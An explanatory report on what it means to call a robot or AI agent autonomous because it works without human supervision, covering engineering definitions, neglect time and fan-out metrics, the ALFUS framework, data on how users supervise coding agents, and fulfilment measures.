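# Independence from Human Supervision as a Criterion of Artificial Autonomy

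## What does it mean to call a robot autonomous because nobody supervises it?

In robotics, a robot is usually called autonomous if it can do its work without a person supervising or correcting it. Philosophers use the word for a being that governs itself. Even an ordinary machine can be autonomous in the first sense and fall well short of the second.

Suppose a railway station buys a cleaning robot. The station manager sets it to clean the concourse between one and four in the morning, so that the floor is clean and dry before the first passengers arrive. Every night for a month, the robot leaves its dock, steers around benches and abandoned suitcases, scrubs the floor and returns to recharge. Nobody watches it, in person or through a camera, and nobody has to free it. Most engineers would readily call this robot autonomous, even though it has cleaned only where, when and for the purpose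 that the manager set.

### What people do for a robot

A person can take part in the robot's work in four ways. They can set the task by choosing the place, the hours and the purpose. They can plan the work by deciding which end of the concourse to start from and when to change the water. They can monitor the robot while it cleans, ready to correct it. And they can intervene by stopping it, steering it round a spill or sending it back over a patch it missed. In the example, the manager set the task, the robot planned its own route, and for a month nobody monitored it or intervened.

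Engineers who study how people oversee automatic machines have divided supervision more finely. Sheridan's *Automation* divides it into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes "supervisory control" just as broadly, as an operator setting the initial conditions for a computer, monitoring it, adjusting it from time to time and receiving information from it. By this definition, the station manager was already supervising when she typed in the schedule. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that such systems can never be completely closed, because the human supervisor must be able to set subgoals, so supervision in this sense never goes away.

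A narrower sense of supervision is more useful for asking whether the station can leave its robot alone. In this sense, supervision means that a person monitors a machine at work and is ready to correct it. An intervention is an act by which a person changes what the machine is doing. The two often go together, but supervision can occur without intervention. If a guard had watched the robot on a screen for the whole month and never touched the controls, the robot would have had some ninety hours of supervision and no interventions. Bächle (2023), in *The age of machine autonomy?*, makes a similar point about the common talk of humans being "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. People call a system "out of the loop" when it no longer requires human control, yet humans still monitor such systems most of the time. A log that recorded only interventions would not show whether the station was paying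 a guard to watch the robot.

Most engineers hold, at least implicitly, that a machine is autonomous to the degree that it can work without human supervision or intervention. This report calls that view the supervision criterion. The criterion does not depend on who set the task, and it depends little on who planned the work. A robot that follows a route a technician loaded in advance may run unattended for just as long as one that finds its own way. A machine's discretion is how much people let it decide about how to carry out a task, and it can have little discretion while being completely independent of supervision.

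The word "can" in the definition also matters because it refers to an ability. If a nervous manager posts a guard for the first month and the robot never needs one, the robot is no less able to work alone. A month without a guard, meanwhile, might go well only because the concourse was empty. Running unattended is therefore evidence of the ability, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the robot encountered during that time.

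### From self-rule to working without an operator

The older meaning comes from the Greek *autos*, "self", and *nomos*, "law". Gransche, in *Normgiving Technology?*, traces it to the right of ancient states to make their own laws, free from foreign domination and from tyranny at home. Immanuel Kant then applied the word to persons, a use that has lasted. For him, rational beings are autonomous because they are subject to a law they can regard themselves as having authored. They need not have invented it. A person can accept a traditional rule as binding and still be autonomous, as long as they could have rejected it. By this standard, Gransche observes, an autonomous car would have to be able to refuse a trip to Munich. The concourse robot would presumably have to be able to refuse to clean the floors.

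"Autonomy", a word for self-legislation, is now also applied to machines such as floor scrubbers. Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Autonomy*, a teaching page that accompanies the roboticist Robin Murphy's textbook, traces the word's use in robotics to an engineering usage as old as the fly-ball governor. This device, a pair of weights that swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the flow of steam, kept the engine at a steady speed with no attendant at the valve. The page distinguishes "computational" autonomy, the capability to perform a task independently, from "political" autonomy, the refusal to have a boss. The governor had only computational autonomy, and it is better evidence for the age of the idea than for the age of the word. Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy*, traces the idea back further, to a Greek water clock of the third century BC, and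 forward to the first aircraft autopilot in 1912.

By the early 1980s the usage was well established in spacecraft engineering. Military satellites then depended on ground operators for routine maintenance and fault diagnosis. In *Final Report of the Autonomous Spacecraft Maintenance Study Group*, written at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for the US Air Force, Marshall and Low (1981) noted that an enemy could attack the ground stations and that operators made mistakes. Recovery was also slow, since operators had to find the fault and work out new commands before the satellite could resume its work. On-board repair might take seconds instead of hours or days. The study group therefore asked for satellites that could run without ground intervention for up to 60 days with no loss of performance, and for up to six months with some acceptable loss.

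A companion document, Marshall's *Goals for Air Force Autonomous Spacecraft* (1981), defined autonomous capability as carrying out tasks on board, including decisions, "without intervention or control from the ground". The ground was still to keep executive control over the satellite's autonomous activities, and its staff were to be able to reprogram the software, so the plan did not involve self-rule. Marshall also set out a scale of autonomy from 0 to 10 and aimed for about level 5, at which a satellite handles by itself the faults that its designers have specified in advance. Only level 10 included adapting the mission's objectives to unforeseen changes. The Air Force could thus call a satellite autonomous even though people on the ground could overrule it at any time.

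Later definitions took the same form. NASA's 2015 technology roadmap, quoted in *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2020), defined autonomy as a system's ability to achieve goals "while operating independently of external control". The practical attraction was again speed, because a spacecraft that analyses and plans on board need not wait for the next commands from Earth. Antsaklis explains the Greek etymology in full, then defines an autonomous system as one that can achieve a set of goals, under a set of uncertainties, by itself and without external intervention. This definition makes a system autonomous only with respect to certain goals, and does not specify where those goals come from.

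Gransche regards calling machines "autonomous" as a metaphor, and a risky one, because people may assume the machines have the free will that the word's older meaning implies. But he grants that most people who speak of technical autonomy mean only something like "functional without user monitoring and interruption", which is very nearly the supervision criterion.

### How common the engineering sense is

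A handful of definitions cannot show what most engineers mean by "autonomous", but Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) surveyed papers that use the term in one part of robotics, human-robot interaction. For *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, they searched two leading conferences and two leading journals for every item up to 31 July 2023 with a word beginning "auton-" in its title, abstract or keywords. They excluded 262 shorter items, such as extended abstracts and videos, which left 500 full papers. Four researchers read 40 of these together until they agreed on how to classify them. A single researcher then classified each of the other 460, asking the others about doubtful cases.

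Kim and colleagues found a definition of "autonomous" in fewer than half of the papers. Of these 235 papers, 98 stated the definition and 137 only implied it. Another 238 used the word purely as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle"; 16 mentioned robot autonomy only when summarising earlier work, and 11 were about human autonomy. The reviewers sorted the definitions into six forms, and a paper could count under more than one, so the counts for the six forms add up to more than 235.

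| Form of autonomy in Kim and colleagues | What varies | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | how far human operators stay out of the robot's work while it runs | 178 |
| Shared | how far operator and robot both take an intentional part | 49 |
| Cognitive | how far the robot reasons, decides or learns | 34 |
| Non-deterministic | how far its behaviour is left open before it starts | 18 |
| Physical | how far the robot takes physical action | 4 |
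| Intentional | how far the robot itself takes a goal-directed part | 3 |

In 178 of the 235, or about 76%, "autonomous" meant that there was no operator. Kim and colleagues assumed that the word had the same meaning, if any, in the 238 papers that used it as a bare label. That assumption is plausible for "autonomous vehicle", but the 76% does not depend on it.

The figure may not apply to other fields. Researchers in this field often run experiments in which a hidden person controls the robot while the participants believe that it acts alone, a method called "Wizard of Oz". They therefore have a special reason to tell readers whether an operator was present, and "autonomous" is a convenient way to say that none was. Definitions used by engineers who build mining trucks or planetary probes may split differently. Also, more than half of the definitions behind the figure were implied, so a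 reviewer had to infer them from the text. Even so, reclassifying a few disputed definitions would not close a gap of 178 to 3.

The three papers at the bottom of the table need not have used "autonomy" in the philosophers' sense. Intentional autonomy, as Kim and colleagues define it, requires a robot to be directed towards a particular goal and to have some internal representation of it, but not to have chosen it. A game-playing robot that evaluates the position and picks the moves most likely to win has a great deal of intentional autonomy, even though a programmer decided that it should play to win. A robot that wanders about a building at random, with no purpose, has none, even if no operator ever goes near it. The concourse robot would score high on operational autonomy. It would also have some intentional autonomy if it represents the clean floor as its goal, regardless of who wanted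 the floor clean.

Under the supervision criterion, it makes no difference whether a robot is given its goal or creates it. The review quotes a definition by Beer and colleagues that makes this explicit. They wrote that a robot pursues a task-specific goal "either given to or created by the robot", without external control.

This usage has continued since robots began to learn much of their behaviour from data. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) define robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive the environment and to act in pursuit of objectives "without direct external guidance, particularly from human operators". They define it this way because self-driving cars, delivery robots and similar machines encounter situations that designers cannot list in advance, and people cannot stand by continuously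 to resolve each one. They also distinguish autonomy from automation in general. A factory welding robot may need no attention for weeks because engineers have arranged its surroundings to prevent surprises, but Gammelli and colleagues reserve "autonomy" for robots that make active decisions in less orderly surroundings. This adds a requirement to the supervision criterion, which on its own would count the welding robot as fully autonomous.

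*Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) calls the engineering sense of autonomy "oddly weak" compared with the philosophical one. Engineers and AI researchers generally mean that an artificial agent can operate without human guidance, and they assume that its goal is fixed. Philosophers generally mean the capacity to decide one's own goal. The difference is easy to overlook when a robot operates well without guidance, as the concourse robot does.

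That robot was an easy case for the engineers because it had no supervision for a month. It would be a harder case if a guard checked the screen for ten minutes each night, or if the robot got stuck under a bench every week and a porter had to pull it out. The criterion makes autonomy a matter of degree, so someone has to count the minutes and the rescues, and judge how much supervision a robot can have and still be called autonomous.

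The manager's instructions raise a different difficulty, which counting cannot settle. According to TAS Functionality Node's *Hasta la vista baby*, a summary from a research group at Bristol, Helen Smith, Kerstin Eder and Jonathan Ives argue that even the adaptable robot of the *Terminator* films is hardly autonomous, because another agent sets its overall goals and limits. On this view, sending the guard home does not make the concourse robot any more autonomous. But if the engineers are right, the robot was autonomous from its first unattended night, even though a person told it what to clean.

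## How are the frequency and duration of supervision measured?

Roboticists usually measure supervision by how long a robot can work before a person has to attend to it, and how much of the person's time that attention takes. The standard measures date from the early 2000s, when a group at Brigham Young University wanted one person to run several robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich (2003) called robots that need no human intervention "an interesting but ultimately marginal goal" and said that people really want "effective servants". Their measures therefore track the person's attention, and a robot counts as more autonomous the less attention it needs.

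### How long a person can leave a robot alone

Olsen and Goodrich illustrate the idea with a simple robot that has to cross a field of trees and rocks to reach a target. The user gives it a compass direction and a distance. It drives until it has covered the distance or met an obstacle, then stops and waits. Suppose its effectiveness is the speed at which it approaches the target. On a single leg of the journey, effectiveness stays level for a while after the user turns away, then drops to zero. The distance to the next obstacle varies from leg to leg, so the average over many legs slopes smoothly downward. This graph of average effectiveness against the time since the user last attended to the robot is called the neglect curve.

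To get a number from the curve, someone has to decide how poor a performance is still acceptable. That minimum is the outcome standard, the lowest quality of result that counts as acceptable for the task. The neglect time is how long the curve takes to fall to it. (A robot can gain neglect time just by driving more slowly, so the figure means little without some measure of the work done.)

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, measured such curves with 40 student volunteers, who guided simulated robots through mazes. Some steered with a joystick, some told the robot what to do at the next junction, and some laid out a series of waypoints. Whenever a student finished with a robot, the software locked them out of it for a set time so that the researchers could see how it performed when neglected. Meanwhile, the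 student worked with a second robot or did arithmetic. After 30 seconds, a robot with waypoints was still making progress at about 40% of its capacity, while robots under the other two schemes had stopped or nearly stopped.

Neglect time depends on the standard of performance the owner accepts, so a reported neglect time is incomplete without that standard. In the same maze, the waypoint robot's neglect time is more than 30 seconds if the standard is 30% of capacity, but less than 30 seconds if it is 60%.

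### From neglect time to attention demand

Neglect time alone does not show how much work a robot makes for people. A robot that runs for an hour and then needs an hour of help saves little labour. Olsen and Goodrich therefore add interaction effort, which is roughly how long a person spends on the robot each time they attend to it. This includes choosing which robot to deal with, finding out what has been happening to it, planning what it should do next, and turning the plan into commands. Most of this work is thinking, which a log of keystrokes would not record.

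With IE for interaction effort and NT for neglect time, the two combine into a fraction:

robot attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

Attention demand is the fraction of each full cycle of attention and neglect that takes up the person's time. A robot that runs alone for 45 minutes and then needs 15 minutes of help has an attention demand of 15/60, or 25%, which leaves the person free for the other 75%. A car with a human driver has almost no neglect time, so its attention demand is close to 100%.

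Turning the fraction upside down gives the fan-out, the number of such robots that one person can run at once:

fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

For the robot in the example, this is 60/15, or four. Crandall and colleagues calculate the same figure differently. While one robot runs alone for 45 minutes, the person has time for 15-minute sessions with three other robots, which makes four robots in total.

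The formula gives an upper limit, which can be far too high. Suppose the station manager in the earlier example took five minutes to type in the schedule, and the robot then cleaned the concourse for ninety hours without help. Its attention demand would be about 0.09%, and she could in theory run more than a thousand such robots. Olsen and Goodrich give several reasons why the real number is lower. There may not be enough work, since a third robot adds nothing in a field with two targets. Robots also get in each other's way. Interaction effort grows with team size, because the person has more robots to choose among and more situations to remember. They suspect that the main limit on fan-out is the time a person needs to catch up with each robot's situation.

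The demand on the person can rise even when neglect time increases. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic and can reason from them unaided for a long time. If the neglect time doubled from 45 to 90 minutes but the instructions took an hour to write instead of 15 minutes, attention demand would rise from 25% to 40%.

Researchers estimate interaction effort indirectly because they can't see when a person is thinking about a robot. One method is to give the person a side task, such as mental arithmetic, and measure how much of it they complete. Another is to give them more robots than anyone could manage and count how many are working at a given moment. Olsen and Wood (2004) used the second method in *Fan-out*. Participants in groups of eight were given 18 robots each and raced for cash prizes to find ten targets in a simulated maze. The prizes were necessary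 because some earlier participants had collected their pay without taking part.

On average, people kept 1.46 robots busy when the robots stopped at the first obstacle, 2.94 when they could bounce off obstacles, and 5.11 when they could plan a path around nearby ones. Olsen and Wood then divided the average time that a robot kept working after a command by the number of robots kept busy, or fan-out, which should give the effort per interaction. All the robots had the same controls, so the effort should have been the same for each type, and it was nearly the same, at 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88. The effort was no longer similar in later races when fan-out fell to about one, because people who could barely keep a single robot going were in effect driving it, which takes a different effort from supervising a team.

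### Two robots with the same attention demand

Even when attention demand is measured accurately, robots with the same value can differ greatly in how often they need supervision. Suppose two robots each need 48 minutes of a person's time during a 480-minute shift. Robot A needs all of it in one session at the start and then works alone for 432 minutes. Robot B needs one minute at a time and works alone for nine minutes after each of its 48 sessions.

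For robot A, the attention demand is 48/(48 + 432), or 10%. For robot B, it is 1/(1 + 9), also 10%. Each robot requires 48 minutes of human attention a day and has a theoretical fan-out of ten.

Crandall and colleagues define a robot's tolerance of neglect as a pair of numbers, neglect time and interaction time, because both affect how a person can combine the robot with other work. The pair is 432 and 48 minutes for robot A, and nine minutes and one minute for robot B. The ratio is the same for both, but robot A's attendant can leave the building for seven hours, while robot B's must always be within reach because the free time comes in nine-minute pieces. An owner therefore cannot tell from the ratio alone whether a robot can work through the night after everyone has gone home, which robot A can do and robot B cannot.

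The difference grows once the attendants' catching-up time is included. Suppose the attendant needs two extra minutes before each session to walk over and find out what the robot has been doing. Robot A's session lengthens to 50 minutes, only about 10.4% of the shift. Robot B now needs three minutes of attention after every nine minutes without it, so its attention demand rises to 25% and its fan-out falls from ten to four.

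One person may also be unable to run both robots, even though together they need only 20% of that person's time. Crandall and colleagues point out that a mixed team is feasible only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the others. Robot B's neglect time is nine minutes, but a session with robot A takes 48, so robot B will wait for most of that session unless the person can interrupt it every nine minutes.

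Long sessions cause long waits when several robots need help at once. If ten robots like A all need their session at the start of the shift, the last one waits 432 minutes, compared with nine minutes if ten robots like B all stop together. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, raised this concern about vehicles that drive themselves except on difficult stretches, such as roundabouts, where a person has to take over. They cite an earlier test in which interventions averaged 161 seconds, so if four vehicles needed help in succession, the last would go unmonitored for more than eight minutes.

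Nickerson and Skiena also simulated the problem, spacing the vehicles so that no two were ever on a difficult stretch together. When 30% of the route was difficult, the fan-out formula predicted that one person could handle 3.3 vehicles. The simulated person managed the equivalent of 2.8 if the vehicles took different routes and 2.3 if they all took the same one. With 70% of the route difficult, the prediction was 1.4 and the results were 1.2 and 1.1. They thought the formula remarkably good for something so simple, but its predictions were too high every time because it leaves out the timing of the demands.

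### Watching without stepping in

Another case is a self-driving van whose safety driver, like the guard in the station example, watches for the whole 480 minutes and never touches the controls.

| Over a 480-minute shift | Robot A | Robot B | Van with safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 1 | 48 | 0 |
| Minutes a person spends interacting | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Minutes a person spends only watching | 0 | 0 | 480 |
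| Longest stretch with nobody attending, in minutes | 432 | 9 | 0 |

Olsen and Wood noticed a minor case of this with their robots. A user who distrusts the robot's distance meter may watch it until the end of a leg of its route. The robot is then what they call "independently active", but the user is not neglecting it and cannot attend to another robot.

Olsen and Goodrich define attention demand by the time a user *must* attend to the robot, so the van's attention demand is 100% if the driver had to be there and 0% if not. An uneventful day might mean that the driver was unnecessary, or that the van fails rarely but without warning, so the driver has to watch every minute despite being needed for only a few seconds a year.

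Neglect time is a poor measure for this second possibility because Crandall and colleagues define it as an expected value, or average. An average is good enough for a floor scrubber, because if it gets stuck earlier than usual, a patch of floor stays dirty until someone comes. A van that leaves the road once in a thousand hours also has a long average neglect time, but its driver could not safely sleep, because the failure could come in any of those hours. To remove the driver, the owner would need evidence that the van fails rarely enough for the risk to be acceptable, or that it can stop safely by itself when something goes wrong. Olsen and Wood's experiments could not address this risk because their simulated robots never crashed. They expected people to trust real robots less because real robots can crash.

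Attention also varies in intensity, which a count of minutes does not measure. Nickerson and Skiena distinguish between checking on a vehicle from time to time and giving it a little attention continuously, as a supervisor might when following many vehicles on a map. A guard who monitors ten robots on screens for eight hours has supervised each robot for eight hours but has worked only eight hours in total. The safety driver has also worked eight hours but supervised only one van. Comparing the two requires knowing how many machines shared each person's attention as well as how long the person was on duty.

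### The ALFUS measures of human independence

In 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began bringing together specialists from government laboratories, the armed forces and their contractors, who wanted common terms for comparing unmanned vehicles. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) reports the results of 17 workshops. The framework scores a machine on the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment and its independence from humans. On independence alone, a washing machine would score highly because it needs nobody during a cycle, even though its task and environment are simple.

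The framework includes five measures of human independence:

- **Intervention time** is the share of the mission during which operators interact with the machine. Huang and colleagues note that in some settings neglect tolerance could serve as the measure.
- **Planning time** is nominally the ratio of human planning time to mission time. The description, however, refers to the portion of the plan that people generate in advance, which is a different quantity. A person could spend an hour on the hardest tenth of a plan.
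- **Who initiates contact** runs from a machine that relies on people to decide what to communicate, through one that asks its operator for approval, to one that identifies the right people and negotiates with them.
- **Level of command** runs from controlling individual motors, through setting a route or assigning tasks, to assigning a whole mission.
- **Workload** is how heavily the work taxes the operator. The group had a provisional scale of low, medium and high but had not settled where one ended and the next began. It considered counting screens or mouse clicks, or the percentage of time that the operator could look away.

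A summary table in the framework combines several of these measures into bands on a scale from 0 (remote control) to 10 (a machine that needs almost no human interaction).

| Share of time a person interacts | What the person and the machine do |
|---|---|
| Approaching zero | The machine works on its own and negotiates with the appropriate people |
| 6–35% | The person sets strategic goals, and the machine keeps people informed |
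| 36–65% | The person sets tactical goals and approves the machine's decisions |
| 66–95% | The person makes the decisions and supplies waypoints |
| No percentage given | Remote control |

Robots A and B both have an interaction time of 10%, which puts them in the 6–35% band. The bands cannot distinguish them, because one long session can take up the same percentage of mission time as 48 short ones.

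The other measures might separate them, depending on what happens in the sessions. If robot B sounds a buzzer whenever it needs its minute, the attendant can read in the next room. If it stops without signalling, the attendant has to keep checking, and the real demand is well above 10%. If the attendant uses each minute to give robot B its next waypoint, the robot fits the 6–35% band by time and the 66–95% band by level of command. Huang and colleagues let each programme define its own levels from the summaries, so the programme's engineers would have to decide which measure counts for more. They also allow averaging the measures into a single score, which would hide the conflict.

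The safety driver fits the bands even less well. The van is at the top of the scale if only handling the controls counts as interaction, but if watching counts too, the driver interacts for 100% of the mission and the van ranks with machines under remote control. Huang and colleagues suggested dividing interaction time into smaller parts, such as "actuation time" and "monitoring time", though they left the details for later work. The van would then have 0% actuation time and 100% monitoring time.

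### Attention given and attention needed

A timesheet records how much attention people gave a robot, which may be more or less than it needed. Olsen and Wood tried to measure neglect time without users by placing a simulated robot at random in a maze, giving it a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. The times they measured were consistently longer than people left the robots alone in practice.

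Videotapes showed that users shortened the time robots ran on their own in two ways. They often saw that a robot was heading for a dead end and redirected it early. They also gave robots short, easy goals because they did not trust them to sort out small problems. Only the second habit reflects distrust, since users who redirected a robot early were responding to a problem that the measurement missed. A robot driving into a dead end still scores as effective until it stops. The robot-only figure therefore overstated the robot's performance, and the figure from real use partly measured the users' behavior.

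Olsen and Wood used what they called activity time, which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. This was easier to measure and predicted fan-out better. But the same robot will have a shorter activity time with a nervous user than with a relaxed one, so activity time is a poor guide to what the robot can do alone.

Robot B shows how misleading the record can be. It can work well for nine minutes at a time. A distrustful attendant who returns after every four minutes spends one minute in five on it, or 20% of the shift. A trusting attendant who stays away for 15 minutes spends one minute in 16, about 6%, but the robot performs below the outcome standard for six of those 16 minutes. Judged by attention alone, robot B looks about three times as demanding with the first attendant, and so less autonomous, even though it is the same robot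 and does worse work with the second.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, deal with the problem by splitting neglect time into the time for which the robot can operate self-sufficiently and the time for which the person estimates that it can. In the example, the robot can operate for nine minutes in both cases, while the attendants estimate four and 15. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, which Perkins and colleagues call potential fan-out, but the number of robots a person actually manages also depends on the estimate.

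They tested this model against the two most widely used earlier ones. Both earlier models overestimated fan-out, as Perkins and colleagues had predicted, and the new one was more accurate. Actual fan-out fell further below its potential as the gap grew between a person's estimate of the robot's ability and its real ability. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports a further study, in which the new model again did better than the two older ones in a new setting with more uncertainty about the surroundings and the robots' behaviour.

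Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, draws on three experiments to argue that the number of robots one person can run depends on how well the robots' capability matches the way the person divides attention, not on the robots' autonomy alone. If so, engineers could double the time a robot can run by itself without enabling its operator to run more robots, because the operator might keep returning at the old interval.

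The supervision criterion concerns what a machine can do, so the relevant measure is the robot's self-sufficient time. The person's estimate of that time affects how much supervision the robot will get. The actual and estimated times are hard to distinguish from the timesheet alone.

### What people do with AI agents

The largest body of data on supervision in everyday use concerns software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people oversee AI agents, which are AI models with tools that let them take actions such as running code or sending messages. It draws on sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which the company could follow from start to finish, and on a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on its Claude models. The data run from late 2025 to early 2026, and agents have improved a great deal since,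 so the patterns are of more lasting interest than the exact figures.

Anthropic timed each "turn" in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from their holidays to more tightly defined work.

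Turn length resembles neglect time but is not the same measure. A turn that ends after 45 seconds because the job is finished doesn't show that the agent would have needed help if it had continued. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn. A long turn also doesn't show whether the user was supervising, because they may have watched the agent's output throughout, like the safety driver, or left.

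By default, Claude Code waits for the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750 sessions. Although the more experienced users relied more on automatic approval, they also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

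Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners check every step beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, and it means that more interventions can accompany less supervision. A beginner who approves forty actions one by one and stops none of them may have supervised more than an experienced user who approves nothing and interrupts once.

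There are other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic raises. Experienced users may take on harder jobs that need more human input, and some may have turned on automatic approval only because they disliked the default setting. Users also often interrupted for reasons other than correcting the agent. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct something, but in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

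Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In ALFUS terms, this concerns who initiates contact. A user who can rely on the agent to stop and ask needs to watch it less, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Among the customers' agents, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on the most complex. Anthropic had a Claude model classify the actions, and manual checks showed that it sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so both percentages are upper bounds. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has very many steps, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that agents need less help with harder tasks.

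Anthropic nevertheless concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people allow them. Part of its evidence is that the longest turns lengthened steadily, without a jump at each new model, as one would expect if users were slowly learning to trust an ability that was already there. It also reports that between August and December 2025, interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Those figures are equally consistent with staff having intervened more than necessary at first and with the agent having improved and needed less help. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to set the periods of neglect themselves, as Crandall and colleagues did with their maze robots, instead of leaving them to the users.

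## How do the quality and difficulty of the work affect the judgement?

Whether a robot needs supervision depends on what it has to achieve. An owner can leave any robot alone indefinitely if the result does not matter. A floor scrubber with a flat battery can stand unattended for a year, but nobody would call it autonomous. A machine needs supervision when its work would otherwise fall below what somebody is prepared to accept. Neglect time already includes such a minimum, because it ends when performance falls to the outcome standard, and the supervision criterion has to include one too.

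### One robot and several standards

Suppose the station manager inspects the concourse on 360 mornings. On 280 of them, the whole floor is clean and dry. On 70, the robot cleaned about nine-tenths of it but missed a strip behind some luggage trolleys. On the other ten, it jammed under a bench and cleaned less than half. Nobody helped it on any of the 360 nights.

| The manager's standard | Nights on which the robot met the quality required | Help the station needs |
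|---|---|---|
| Nine-tenths of the floor, on 95% of nights | 350 of 360 (97%) | None |
| Nine-tenths of the floor, every night | 350 of 360 (97%) | Someone to free the robot on ten nights |
| The whole floor, on 95% of nights | 280 of 360 (78%) | Someone to put things right on at least 62 nights |

The robot behaves the same way in every row. Each standard specifies how good the result must be and how often it must be that good, and raising either requirement can mean that a robot that needed no attendant now needs one.

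The manager chooses the standard, but whether the robot meets it is a fact about the robot and the station, so autonomy is not a matter of taste. Similarly, whether a bridge can carry a forty-tonne lorry doesn't depend on who decided to send one over it. A stricter standard can never reduce the supervision a given robot needs.

The standard of work required can change which of two robots is more autonomous, so the comparison has no answer until someone sets that standard. Suppose a small scrubber cleans at 95% of the ideal for two hours and then stops for fresh water, while a large one with worn brushes cleans at 70% for ten hours. If 60% is good enough, a manager can leave the large scrubber alone five times as long as the small one. If she wants 90%, she can leave the small scrubber alone for two hours and the large one not at all.

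### Gaining neglect time by slowing down

Olsen and Goodrich saw that a designer could increase neglect time without improving the robot. Suppose a robot meets an obstacle every 60 metres and then waits for a person to redirect it. If it travels at 1 metre per second, the person can leave it for 60 seconds. At half that speed, the neglect time doubles to 120 seconds, but the robot covers 30 metres per minute instead of 60 and is no better at getting round obstacles.

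Attention demand also improves. If each redirection takes 20 seconds, it falls from 20/80, or 25%, to 20/140, or about 14%, and the fan-out rises from four robots to seven. But the three extra robots add no coverage. Four fast robots and seven slow ones both cover 180 metres per minute, including stops, because the person spends 20 seconds on every 60 metres in either case. Measuring attention per metre would reveal this. So would an outcome standard that included a minimum speed. If the minimum were 0.75 metres per second, the slow robot's neglect time would be zero.

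Whether slowness is a defect depends on the purpose of the trip. Olsen and Goodrich add that driving slowly might be very effective if the robot's job were to study rocks and trees along the way.

The difficulty of the surroundings matters in the same way. Olsen and Goodrich note that enlarging the field would not change the neglect curve if the obstacles were equally dense, but packing them more closely would. With an obstacle every 30 metres, the faster robot would need help after 30 seconds. A neglect time therefore describes a robot in a certain kind of place, and a buyer who plans to use the robot somewhere more cluttered should expect a shorter neglect time.

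### Success as a share of everything the robot might do

In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz build the task and the surroundings into a formal measure. They specify a task by listing the possible states of the world, the allowed starting states, the goal states, how one state leads to another, and a deadline. They define a robot as hardware running an algorithm. When someone switches it on, the world passes through a sequence of states, called a trajectory, that depends partly on what the robot does.

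The robot's behaviour potential is the set of all trajectories that its algorithm can produce before the deadline, from any starting state. Its success potential is the set of those trajectories that pass through a goal state in time. Fulfilment is the ratio of the two:

fulfilment = size of success potential / size of behaviour potential

A fulfilment of 1 means the robot succeeds wherever it starts, so it never needs help. The outcome standard is part of the definition, because someone has to choose the goal states and the deadline before calculating fulfilment.

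Their main example is a thermostat that controls an air conditioner in a room with no heater. Its task is to bring the room to the chosen temperature or below within 20 minutes, and the room may start anywhere between −30 and 30°C. If the room starts cool, the thermostat has already succeeded. If it starts hot, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which brings the temperature down in time if it is powerful enough. Every trajectory succeeds, so fulfilment is 1. Goodrich and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is autonomous in the sense of not needing human input, but not in the sense of being capable of many interesting behaviours, because its behaviour potential is small. (Whether it has a goal of its own is a separate matter.)

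The perfect score also depends heavily on an easy goal, under which a room at −30°C counts as a success. Suppose instead that the thermostat is set to 20°C and the room has to end up between 18 and 22°C. With no heater, and ignoring any warmth from outside, the thermostat fails whenever the room starts below 18°C, which is 48 of the 60 degrees in the starting range. If each degree counts equally, fulfilment drops from 1 to 0.2, even though the thermostat and air conditioner are the same.

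Goodrich and colleagues also demonstrate the measure on a simulated robot that has to cross a grid from the bottom left corner to the top right, through narrow gaps in an irregular wall. The robot loses a point for moving into a wall and gains two for reaching the goal. It does not always move in the chosen direction. A discount factor sets how much future rewards are worth now, and an algorithm then works out the best action for every cell.

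In one set of 50 runs, the robot moved in the intended direction only 40% of the time, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a limit of 40 steps. It never reached the goal (fulfilment 0/50). Collisions in the gaps were so likely, and the discounted reward so small, that the best policy was to stay near the start. In another set, the robot moved in the intended direction 90% of the time, with a discount factor of 0.999 and a limit of 60 steps. It reached the goal in all 50 runs.

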